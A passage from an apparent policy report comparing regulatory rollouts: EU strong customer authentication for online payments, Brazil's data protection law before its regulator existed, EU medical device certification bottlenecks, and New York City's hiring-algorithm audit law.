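| Non-compliant requests, reported by acquirers | 58% | 54% | 41% | 8% |

Most of the preparation happened in the last three months before the deadline, and most of the change in actual payments came in the four months after it. Lack of equipment does not fully explain the delay. Multiplying the national medians for shops, cards and customers (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.76) gives a rough estimate that a little over 60% of payments could have gone through a full check in December 2020, assuming the three were ready independently of one another. Yet card issuers still reported that 60% of payments broke the rule, which suggests that many payments went unchecked although everyone involved could have run the check. A shop that switched on the check early added a step to its checkout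 that competitors did not have, and it gained little by doing so before January 2021.

The intermediate milestones seem to have mattered less than the end date. In March 2020 the EBA lifted the first of them, the deadline for national regulators' first progress reports, because of the pandemic, but it kept the end date. A reply to merchants in the Merchant Risk Council's *MRC Correspondence with European Commission and European Banking Authority on SCA Deadline*, apparently from the Commission, acknowledged the pandemic but stressed that the market had known the rules since at least November 2017. Still, the end date was less strict than it appears. Banco de España, the Spanish central bank, reported that some national authorities considered phasing in the check in early 2021, starting with large payments and gradually including smaller ones.

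The plan solved a problem that ordinary forbearance would have left unsolved. Everyone in the chain knew when everyone else was due to switch on, and regulators had figures showing which countries were behind. It is impossible to tell whether a plain extension to the same date would have worked as well, because the plan covered every EU country and the FCA's notices contain no comparable figures for the UK.

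The compliance figures also make the result look better than it was, and much of the new compliance came from sorting payments into exempt categories. PSD2's standards exempt some payments, such as small ones and those that a payment firm with low fraud rates judges to be low-risk. The share of payments for which card issuers used an exemption rose from an average of 12% at the end of 2020 to 35% in April 2021, while the median share for which they asked for strong authentication rose only from 16% to 28%. The EBA warned that some firms had reported exemptions inaccurately. The average share of non-compliant payments was 19%, higher than the median because a few countries lagged far behind.

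During the migration, the EBA saw some EU merchants avoid the check by signing up with acquirers outside the EU, where no rule required it. The EBA considered this unlawful, but the directive did not explicitly address it.

### Fraud and failed payments

Between June 2020 and April 2021, fraud reported by card issuers fell from 0.12% to 0.06% of the value of online card payments. Half of the drop came before the end of December, when most payments still broke the rule, so strong authentication probably explains only part of it. The April figure may also be too low, because banks discover some fraud after the reporting date.

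The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, has better data. In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had twice the fraud rate without strong authentication as with it. When the recipient's payment firm was outside the area, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. Banks choose which payments to exempt, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the pattern held in all six half-years studied. The more widely quoted finding that card fraud is about seventeen times higher outside the area than on domestic payments is weaker evidence, because foreign shops differ from domestic ones in more than their security checks.

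The exemptions have worked less well than they were designed to. Online card payments that firms exempted as low-risk in 2024 had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, about the same as the 0.091% for all online card payments. Firms also reported 26% of their unchecked online card payments as outside the rule's scope, which the EBA and ECB considered high enough to investigate.

Bank transfers show the reverse pattern, with more fraud where the bank did apply strong authentication. The two institutions explain that banks exempt mostly safe transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts. Authentication also cannot help when a criminal persuades the real customer to send the money. This kind of deception made up 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier, and customers bore about 85% of the losses on transfers. Total payment fraud in the area rose from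 3.5 billion euros to 4.2 billion. In Ireland, losses grew by more than a quarter in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). The rules reduced the kind of fraud that legislators had in mind in 2015, but criminals have since turned to deceiving customers into making payments themselves.

In EuroCommerce's *Retail Joint Letter on measuring the impact of SCA* (April 2021), trade associations wrote that delays between the bank's authentication page and the final confirmation of payment confused customers, who gave up on purchases. They said shops lost significant sales as a result. Retailers had an interest in looser rules, and they relied on figures from CMSPI, a consultancy that advises merchants on payments. But regulators could not use the migration data to refute the retailers' claims, because they had asked firms to report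 compliance and fraud, and not how many honest customers failed or abandoned the check.

In its 2022 review, the EBA proposed direct legal requirements for card networks, gateways and shops, so that a future security rule would also bind the companies that have to implement it. One idea was to make shops liable for fraud if they had not installed the necessary software. But the agency expected that its national counterparts, which supervise payment firms, would struggle to enforce anything against shops.

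## Brazil's data protection law took effect before its regulator existed (2020 to 2021)

Brazil adopted its data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), in August 2018, and it came into force on 18 September 2020. Its regulator, the Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), had no directors at that point, so it could not choose to hold off enforcement, as European payment regulators did for a time with a binding rule. The president appointed the ANPD's head seven weeks after the law took effect, and the ANPD could not impose penalties until 1 August 2021. Until then, anyone who wanted to enforce the LGPD had to go to court or to an authority whose main job was something else.

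### A start date that changed overnight

Before the pandemic, Congress had already moved the LGPD's start from February to August 2020. On 29 April 2020 the government issued a provisional measure, an order that takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress confirms it in time. The measure dealt with an emergency pandemic benefit and also moved the LGPD's start to 3 May 2021, as the law firm Machado Meyer (2020) explains. In May 2020 the Senate voted instead for an August start with penalties a year later, as the software vendor Privacy Tools (2020) reported, and a law of June 2020 set 1 August 2021 as the date for penalties.

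The provisional measure was due to lapse on 26 August. On 25 August the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, agreed with the government on a compromise start date of 31 December, which left the Senate one day to vote (Congresso em Foco, 2020). After a senator raised a point of order, the Senate removed the delay because it had already considered the question of postponement (Koury Lopes Advogados, *Senate Decides Not To Postpone The Entry Into Force Of The LGPD*, 2020). The LGPD therefore took effect as soon as the president signed the rest of the measure.

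*Brazilian Senate reverses course, national privacy law in effect* (Santa Rosa, 2020) reports that technology firms had celebrated the Chamber's vote a day earlier. A specialist told the journalist Mendes that the dispute over the start date was a real soap opera.

### Firms and public bodies at the start

The Jornal do Tocantins reported that firms that had put off compliance work rushed to consultancies and law firms in the days after the Senate's vote. The newspaper relied on what consultancies said about their own business, but the account is plausible because the delay would have been the third in two years, and firms that waited had been right to expect the first two.

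Complying with the LGPD cost enough that at least one company went to court over the tax treatment. In 2021 a federal court in Campo Grande ruled that this spending was a necessary business input and so earned a credit against two federal taxes, according to Mayer Brown's *Milestones for Data Protection in Brazil Based on the LGPD Framework*.

Some organisations ignored even simple duties for years. The LGPD requires most organisations to appoint a data protection officer and publish that person's name. The first company that the ANPD fined, in 2023, appointed one only during the proceedings, according to the European Commission's assessment of Brazil's system, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026). In 2025 the ANPD was still inspecting 20 large organisations over this duty, according to its president's presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, *Importância, planejamento,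 propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho, 2025).

Public bodies also started slowly, and several misread the law. Machado Meyer found that few had published the required information on their websites. The telecommunications regulator, Anatel, announced that consent was the only legal basis for using personal data, although the LGPD lists ten. The court of appeals in Brasília confused the controller with the operator, who processes data on the controller's behalf. The public prosecutors of Rio Grande do Sul made a similar mistake about their own staff. São Paulo's court of appeals did better, publishing its compliance plan and creating new case categories to count LGPD disputes.

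These errors mattered beyond the bodies' own websites, because until the ANPD could act, courts and prosecutors were the LGPD's main enforcers.

### Who could act without a regulator

Only the ANPD may impose the LGPD's own penalties, which include fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (about 8.7 million US dollars in 2020) per breach. But the LGPD also makes organisations pay for damage caused by their unlawful use of data. The International Association of Privacy Professionals explained that individuals, public prosecutors and consumer agencies could therefore act from the day the law took effect. A judge may shift the burden of proof to the company if the claim seems true or if the claimant would struggle to produce evidence.

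Brazil's Consumer Protection Code and a 2014 law on the internet already covered some misuse of data, and the civil code provided a general basis for claiming compensation. In 2014 the federal consumer department fined a telecommunications company 3.5 million reais for selling customers' browsing data and tracking them for advertising.

People could sue cheaply in small claims courts, where they need no lawyer and pay nothing even if they lose, the lawyer Daniel Becker told IAPP (2020). Congress had required people to approach a company before complaining to the regulator, the ANPD, but it could not require the same step before a lawsuit because the constitution guarantees access to the courts. Brazil had more than 80 million pending lawsuits, and Becker feared that the total could reach 200 million.

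Within days of the LGPD taking effect, prosecutors for Brazil's Federal District filed the first public civil action under it, a suit in the public interest, alleging that a seller was trading the personal data of 500,000 people. Accounts of the result conflict. Machado Meyer reports that the judge dismissed the case because the website was down for maintenance, while Mayer Brown reports a judgment for the prosecutors that applied the LGPD retroactively. The two firms may be describing separate suits, since the defendant is a website in one account and a marketplace user in the other.

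The first judgment to cite the LGPD came on 29 September 2020, eleven days after the law took effect. The court ordered a construction company to pay a customer 10,000 reais for sharing the customer's details with banks and other firms, which then made unwanted contact. The company had almost certainly shared the details before the LGPD applied. Meanwhile, a student in Pernambuco sued over having to give biometric data to top up a bus pass.

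### How judges read consent

Under the LGPD, as under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for using someone's data. One basis is consent, and another is legitimate interest, which lets an organisation use data for its own reasons if those reasons do not override the person's rights. European firms had worked with these concepts since the 1995 directive, but Brazil had no such history, and Becker predicted that the courts would have to decide what the concepts meant.

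*Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026), an annual study by the research institute IDP and the legal database Jusbrasil, analysed 5,555 court rulings from October 2024 to October 2025 that cited specific articles and discussed the LGPD in substance. The study used AI tools to classify the rulings and checked samples by hand, with an accuracy of about 94%.

Many of the disputes concern credit bureaus, which collect data on people's debts and payments. Claimants argue that a bureau needs their consent, but judges mostly disagree because the LGPD has a separate legal basis for protecting credit. Judges are stricter about marketing, and some have struck down contract clauses that let a company pass on customers' data, ruling that the consent was too general to be valid. They also often find that pensioners' data was shared without consent, for example in suits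 over unauthorised deductions from benefits.

There is a rough pattern on consent. Legitimate interest appears to have mattered less, and Silva and colleagues concentrate on credit protection, the exercise of legal rights and consent. Even the pattern on credit bureaus is provisional, because in December 2025 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for federal statutes, selected two appeals to decide whether bureaus may sell or disclose ordinary personal data without notice or consent.

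Judges agree less about compensation. In March 2023 one panel of the Superior Court held that the victim of a leak of ordinary data must prove actual harm. In August 2025 another panel presumed harm from the improper disclosure itself. Three months later a third panel again required proof. A company that leaks a list of names and addresses may owe compensation to everyone on it or only to those who can show damage, depending on which judges hear the case.

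The top courts could settle such disputes, but they issued only nine of the 2,450 rulings that dealt with legal bases. First-instance courts issued 1,717. Appeals are also slow. One customer sued in 2021 after her telephone company let a fraudster take over her number and empty her accounts. The appeal court in Minas Gerais confirmed her compensation in May 2025, based on both the consumer code and the LGPD's duty to keep data secure.

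### The regulator after 2020

The government published a decree setting out the ANPD's structure the day after the Senate's vote, but the decree took effect only when the authority's head was appointed (Cohen, Carvalho and colleagues, *Brazil's LGPD comes into force without national data protection authority*, 2020). According to the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), the authority began with 36 posts, borrowed all its staff from other public bodies and relied on the presidency's contracts for basic services.

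The ANPD's first guidance came quickly by comparison. In February 2021 it told firms how to report security breaches, and in May it published a guide to the terms that the Brasília court had confused, according to the timeline in Demarest's *Scope of the ANPD* (2024). In March it also signed an agreement with the federal consumer secretariat to investigate breaches together and avoid a mass of lawsuits.

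The ANPD gained the power to fine in August 2021, but it adopted its procedure for inspections and penalties only that October and its method for calculating fines in 2023. A few months later it issued its first fines, totaling 14,400 reais, against a company that had offered lists of WhatsApp contacts for election advertising. Firms had by then been subject to the LGPD for more than two and a half years. The consumer department's 2014 fine had been over 240 times larger.

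By December 2025 the ANPD had completed 27 inspections and imposed six sanctions, according to Ortunho. Its other powers have had more effect. In July 2024 it ordered a large social media platform to stop using personal data to train generative AI and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of noncompliance.

The ANPD's staff grew from 50 in 2021 to 157 in 2025. But Ortunho, who was arguing for more money, presented figures in which its budget fell from 38 million reais in 2022 to 14 million in 2025, when Anatel's comparable figure was 280 million. With 14 million reais, the ANPD could not inspect many companies.

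The ANPD became legally separate from the presidency in 2022. In September 2025 the government turned it into a regulatory agency with 200 permanent specialist posts, a change Congress confirmed in February 2026. The government also made the agency responsible for a new law on children's safety online. That law applied from 17 March 2026, three weeks before the agency's new structure took effect and while the agency was still waiting for most of its new staff.

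On 26 January 2026 the EU and Brazil each recognised the other's data protection as adequate, so firms can send personal data between them without extra safeguards. The EU requires an independent regulator, among other conditions, which gave Brazil a commercial reason to strengthen the ANPD. The European Commission said the ANPD had "a strong record of enforcement". Six sanctions in more than four years hardly support that, although the Commission also considered the courts and Brazil's other laws.

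### Did the courts fill the gap?

Without the courts, nobody could have obtained an order under the LGPD for more than ten months. The construction company's customer also won compensation, which the ANPD has no power to award.

The lawsuits were probably a weak deterrent, though. *Relatório do Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (Kremer, Machado and colleagues, 2024) reports that the annual study found 584 court documents mentioning the LGPD between October 2020 and October 2021. Even if each had been an award of 10,000 reais, the total would have been 5.8 million, less than an eighth of the maximum fine for a single breach. A large public civil action could have cost a company more, but the early results of the best-known one were doubtful.

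The annual count of cases later rose to 1,789, then 7,503, 15,921 and, in 2024–25, 24,634. These figures overstate the growth in real disputes because the latest search used broader terms than the 2023 one and many documents mention the law only in passing. Still, most of the litigation came after the ANPD had its full powers, which suggests that the lack of a regulator was not the only reason people sued.

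Lawyers worried at the time that scattered suits would produce wrong readings of the law and leave the future regulator, the ANPD, with little authority. They were largely right about guidance. In the first year, judges mostly cited the LGPD's general principles, often without naming an article, which gave other firms little to follow. A simpler explanation for the ANPD's later weakness is its limited staff and budget.

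An earlier regulator would have helped only partly. Congress confirmed the ANPD's creation in July 2019, but the agency had no head for another sixteen months. It published its guide to basic terms about six months after that appointment, so if the president had appointed the directors promptly, the guide could have been ready well before firms had to comply. The guide to legitimate interest took more than three years and appeared in 2024. Even with prompt appointments, at the same pace it would have come about two years after the LGPD took effect. As of December 2025, the ANPD had not begun its rule-making on consent, the question that judges had been deciding since 2020.

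## EU medical device rules started with too few certifiers (2017 to 2028)

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) bars manufacturers from selling most devices until a notified body has certified them, so a shortage of these bodies can keep a safe product off the market. Courts cannot certify a device such as a heart valve themselves, as Brazilian courts could apply a data protection law without a regulator.

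*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) replaced two directives from the 1990s. Legislators wanted stricter checks after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a notified body's approval. The regulation required notified bodies to reapply for their own approval under tougher conditions, and manufacturers to have devices already on sale recertified.

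### From approval of the certifier to sale of the device

The MDR sorts devices by risk. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, such as wheelchairs. Hearing aids (class IIa), ventilators (class IIb) and pacemakers (class III) need a notified body. The MDR also moved much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment out of class I, so many developers needed a notified body for the first time. The chain works as follows:

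1. A certification company applies to its national authority. The authority examines its staff, independence and procedures, and a team of experts from the Commission and other member states inspects it on site. Once the company has corrected any shortcomings, the authority designates it for particular types of device.
2. A manufacturer applies to a notified body whose designation covers its device. If the body accepts, the two sign a contract, which the MDR calls a written agreement.
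3. The body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, production and complaints. For riskier devices it also reviews the technical file, including the clinical evidence.
4. The manufacturer answers questions and fixes problems, and the body issues a certificate valid for up to five years.
5. The manufacturer attaches the CE mark and may sell the device throughout the EU. The body keeps auditing it, sometimes without notice.

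Certification companies could seek designation under the MDR from November 2017, and the regulation was to apply from 26 May 2020. All designations under the old directives would lapse that day, according to the original transitional article in *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020). The first body obtained its new designation in January 2019, so manufacturers had no one to apply to for MDR certification for more than half of their three-year preparation period.

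### Certifiers and certificates over time

When the MDR began to apply in May 2021, about twenty certifying bodies were designated under it, compared with roughly fifty under the old directives. In a later proposal, circulated by the Council of the European Union, the Commission called the number "very low" and said it had created bottlenecks. The number reached 52 by February 2026, nearly nine years after the law was adopted.

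The best figures on their work come from a regular survey of all notified bodies, which the Commission ran at first and then paid outside researchers to continue. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives these running totals under the MDR:

| | Applications received | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2,721 | 340 |
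| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The bodies issued about 100 certificates a month in the first seventeen months and about 400 a month over the next forty. Applications and certificates do not match up case by case, because one application can lead to several certificates and some bodies changed how they counted. Nearly 10,000 of the applications were for changes to certificates that manufacturers already held, and only a little over half of the certificates were first-time ones. The totals therefore overstate how many devices had come through the new system.

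Most applicants got a written agreement within two months, but the review took much longer. Of the bodies that had certified a quality system, 62% typically needed 13 to 18 months after signing the agreement. When the manufacturer also needed a product certificate, 51% reported 13 to 18 months and another 31% reported 19 to 24.

### Missing standards and an unfinished database

The Commission published the first references to harmonised standards under the MDR in July 2021, two months after manufacturers had to start complying. That short list dealt mainly with sterilisation. The standards for quality management and risk management, which nearly every manufacturer uses, followed in 2022. The Commission was still adding standards in 2026, when it gave companies five years to adapt to a new one on symbols, according to *Euro Roundup*, a news digest from RAPS, a society of regulatory affairs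 professionals.

Harmonised standards may also be the wrong tool for deciding how much clinical evidence a high-risk device needs, which is the hardest judgement. The BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents European medical societies, wants the Commission to issue common specifications instead. These are detailed requirements that the Commission adopts itself and manufacturers must normally follow. The alliance warned that two notified bodies may reach different results on similar devices.

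Legislators delayed one part of the MDR until the specifications it depended on applied. The regulation covers some products without a medical purpose, such as dermal fillers and liposuction equipment, but only from 22 June 2023, when the common specifications for them took effect. Certification was still slow. By February 2026, 39 of the 52 notified bodies had issued no certificates for these products, although demand was also small, at a few hundred requests.

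EUDAMED, the EU's device database, was late as well. Its six planned parts covered companies, devices, certificates, clinical studies, incidents and inspections. In May 2021 only the part for registering companies was open, and its use was voluntary. A 2024 amendment let the Commission make the parts compulsory one at a time, and the first four became compulsory in May 2026. Until then, authorities had no complete public record of which devices and certificates existed. RAPS reported that notified bodies were still asking in 2026 for access to the database for their oversight work.

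### What manufacturers did

Many companies renewed their old certificates before the MDR applied. This was lawful and sensible, since a certificate renewed under the directives could remain valid for years, in most cases until May 2024 at the latest. But it meant that a large share of the old certificates was due to expire in the same few months. The Commission counted more than 20,000 that still had to be replaced when it proposed an extension in early 2023. At the pace of the first seventeen months, issuing that many new certificates would have taken about seventeen years. The pace was rising, and old and new certificates do not correspond one to one, but there was no prospect of finishing by 2024.

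More than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product portfolios to cope with the new rules, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, reported by RAPS. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, surveyed nearly 500 manufacturers in 2022, and about half said they no longer put the EU first when launching new devices. Those respondents wanted more time and lighter rules, and they knew the results would be used to argue for both. Companies also drop products that sell badly, and it is hard to separate that from the cost of certification in a questionnaire. The percentages are therefore less trustworthy than the direction of the findings, which is credible because a fixed cost of certification weighs most on products with few buyers.

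Most independent evidence on shortages is about the risk of them. Romania's medicines and devices agency, ANMDMR, attributed the 2023 extension to an imminent risk of device shortages and a public health crisis. Doctors who treat children with heart defects warned that they were losing specialised catheters, which sell in very small numbers. Neither source shows how many devices hospitals across the EU could no longer buy, or how many of those losses the MDR caused.

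### More time, on conditions

The EU postponed the MDR twice, in different ways. In April 2020, a month before the rules were due to apply, legislators moved the application date to 26 May 2021 because of the pandemic. This benefited every manufacturer, prepared or not. It also gave certification companies another year to obtain designations, but too few did.

The 2023 amendment extended old certificates but did not change the MDR's application date, so only devices already on the market gained time. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a written agreement by 26 September 2024, according to Team-NB, the association of notified bodies. It also needed a quality system that met the MDR, and it could not significantly change the device's design or purpose. Manufacturers that met these conditions could keep selling their old devices until the end of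 2027 for most class III devices and riskier implants, and until the end of 2028 for most others. If a certificate had expired before the amendment took effect, the extension applied only if the manufacturer had signed with a notified body before the expiry or a national authority had granted an exemption. The Johner Institute's *Article 120* reproduces the amended text.

The survey figures suggest that the conditions worked. Manufacturers and notified bodies signed about 5,400 new agreements between February and October 2024, a period that included both deadlines, compared with 2,900 in the eight months before and about 1,700 in the eight months after. The last figure is too low because one body changed how it counted. Companies that had been waiting for another general delay now had a reason to start. European payment regulators had set a similar condition, giving extra time only to firms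 with an agreed migration plan.

A signed agreement proves only that the manufacturer has a place in the queue. Its file may still be incomplete, and the extension gave it up to four years to finish the work. Another weakness is that new devices got no extension. A start-up with a better product needed a full MDR certificate before its first sale and had to compete for the same reviewers as established companies, whose older products could stay on the market. Until 2028, eleven years after the law's adoption, patients will still receive some devices approved under rules that legislators had judged too weak.

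The EU's parallel regulation on laboratory tests and other diagnostics had the same shortage. It applied from May 2022, and a year later only ten bodies could certify under it. By early 2026 there were nineteen. In 2024 legislators extended its transition too, setting different dates for different risk classes to give the bodies a "manageable distribution" of applications, according to the text on EurLexa.

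### Were the certifiers really the bottleneck?

By 2026 notified bodies were no longer the only cause of delay. They had refused 989 applications, about 3% of the total, and cited a lack of resources 30 times, compared with 156 refusals for devices outside their designation and 131 for incomplete applications. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. In an earlier round of the survey, manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time a certification took and notified bodies for 42%, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.

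These figures come from the notified bodies, which have an interest in blaming manufacturers, and they leave out manufacturers that never found a body willing to take an application. They also describe a later period. In 2021 there were about twenty bodies, so a manufacturer might have had no suitable one to apply to, and it had little experience of what reviewers would accept. The late start probably caused some of the incomplete files, because companies could not learn from reviews they were unable to begin.

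The steps the law required made the early shortage of certifiers predictable. A new certifier had to recruit engineers and clinicians, write procedures, pass an inspection by experts from several countries and correct any faults before it could review its first device. That took years, and setting a deadline for manufacturers could not speed it up. Legislators could have given certifiers a longer head start or let existing ones continue provisionally while their new applications were pending, much as the amended AI Act now does.

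### The proposed revision

The MDR required the Commission to evaluate it by May 2027, and the Commission started in 2024. On 16 December 2025 it proposed a revision of both device regulations. The proposal would simplify the rules, set time limits for certification and clarify how the rules apply to devices containing AI (Baker McKenzie, 2025). It would also end the five-year limit on certificates, which requires every device to go through renewal and takes up reviewers' time. Other changes would amend the AI Act's list of product laws and expand the European Medicines Agency's support for expert panels on devices (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

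The time limits would help manufacturers only when a notified body is slow for no good reason. If the body lacks staff, or the manufacturer takes months to answer questions, a deadline will not get the review finished and might lead to more refusals.

TÜV-Verband, an association whose members include notified bodies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits and reduce other checks. Its members earn money from audits, but the objection has some merit, because Poly Implant Prothèse knew in advance when inspectors would visit and hid its industrial silicone from them.

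In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) reported that the overhaul was expected to be adopted by the summer, but it was not. The European Parliament's public health committee later approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), after which Parliament and the member states must agree on a final text. Until they do, the existing rules require manufacturers of the riskiest older devices to finish certification by the end of 2027.

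## New York City's hiring algorithm law left employers to decide whether it covered them (2023)

European device makers had to have a heart valve certified by one of a few approved organizations before they could sell it. New York City's law on hiring software also relies on outside auditors, but the city has no approval process for them, and an employer that concludes the law does not cover its software can skip the audit.

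Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants and candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days beforehand and tell them what the tool assesses. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, according to the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021).

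### Two postponements

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, to take effect on 1 January 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, had almost fourteen months to write the detailed rules. It first proposed a penalty schedule in spring 2022, with a $375 fine for a first violation. It did not publish draft rules explaining what the law required until 23 September 2022, about fourteen weeks before employers had to comply.

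After employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups sent comments, the department issued a second draft on 23 December, nine days before the law took effect. It postponed enforcement to 15 April 2023 because it had received so many comments that it needed another hearing. The department made more changes after the second round of comments and issued the final rules in April. It also moved enforcement to 5 July, so employers had about three months with the final text. Its answers to frequently asked questions are dated 29 June, six days before enforcement began.

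The law therefore bound employers for six months before enforcement began, and for the first three months the definition of a covered tool was still a draft. But the city finished its rules before enforcing them, which European regulators often had not done, so late rules alone cannot explain what happened next.

### How the audit works

The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool lets through. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Here is an invented example:

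| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.60 |

Auditors calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, because a tool can treat women and men alike overall and still reject one group of women more often. American agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. This is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit, and Local Law 144 sets no limit of its own.

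Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but men hold nine of the ten highest scores. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet an employer that takes only the top ten will interview nine men and one woman.

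The final rules are also weak on small groups. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary still gives the group's size and selection rate. In the city's example of a résumé screener, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American and Alaska Native women. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit that ratio.

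### What the final rules left out

The department keeps no list of approved auditors. Anyone capable of impartial judgement may audit a tool if they had no part in developing, distributing or using it and neither work for nor have a financial stake in the employer or the software vendor.

Auditors also had no detailed standard to follow. They must normally use records of how the tool treated real applicants, but may use "test data" if there are too few records for a statistically significant result. The city did not define statistical significance, and it set no requirements for test data, to allow for "flexibility and development of best practices". It also said that the law requires no particular action if an audit shows a large disparity, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

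The most important omission was a definition of scope that employers could not easily avoid. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the final rules, a tool does this only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

An employer that gives a software score and a recruiter's rating equal weight is outside the law because neither outweighs the other, but an employer that gives the same software's score 51% of the weight is covered. The September draft would also have covered tools that "modify" a human conclusion, but the city removed that word from the December draft to keep the definition "focused". An employer that decides it is outside the law does not have to tell anyone or write down why.

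### A missing report does not prove a breach

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for the required audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. With follow-up emails to employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

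These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may use no such tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and be withholding it to reduce legal risk. It may have sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page that is hard to find. An employer using a covered tool would be in breach if it did not know about the law, was still looking for an auditor or was withholding its audit, but an outsider cannot tell these cases apart from the innocent ones. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", and it prevents researchers from counting the employers that break the law.

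Of the 26 employers that answered the follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city, which may be the clearest sign that the law changed anyone's conduct. The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also never submitted applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

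### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

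Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier Cornell sample, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. Both findings can be true because each audit reports many ratios, so a few low ones can be spread over a large share of audits.

Missing data makes these ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose 45 of a group's 100 known applicants advanced, and another 50 applicants are of unknown background. If all 50 belonged to that group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 30%, if none of them advanced, to 63%, if all did. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as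 the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how a tool treats real people. Publishing such an audit is close to symbolic compliance. More than half of the audits reported an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if auditors follow the rule and divide by the highest rate. A technical standard or accreditation could have prevented problems like these.

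Employers also seem to have lost interest. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year while a tool is in use. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, and the search ended before the end of 2024.

### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the system "ineffective". The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

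Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts these bias audits and gains business from stricter enforcement. The department had a formal investigation workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it made little use of either.

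The 32 names came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The department's review therefore covered only companies that had disclosed something, which gave employers unsure whether the law applied to them another reason to publish nothing.

Otherwise the department waited for complaints, and hardly any came. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post, reports two in two years. Few applicants can know that software rejected them, and complaining was difficult. When state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

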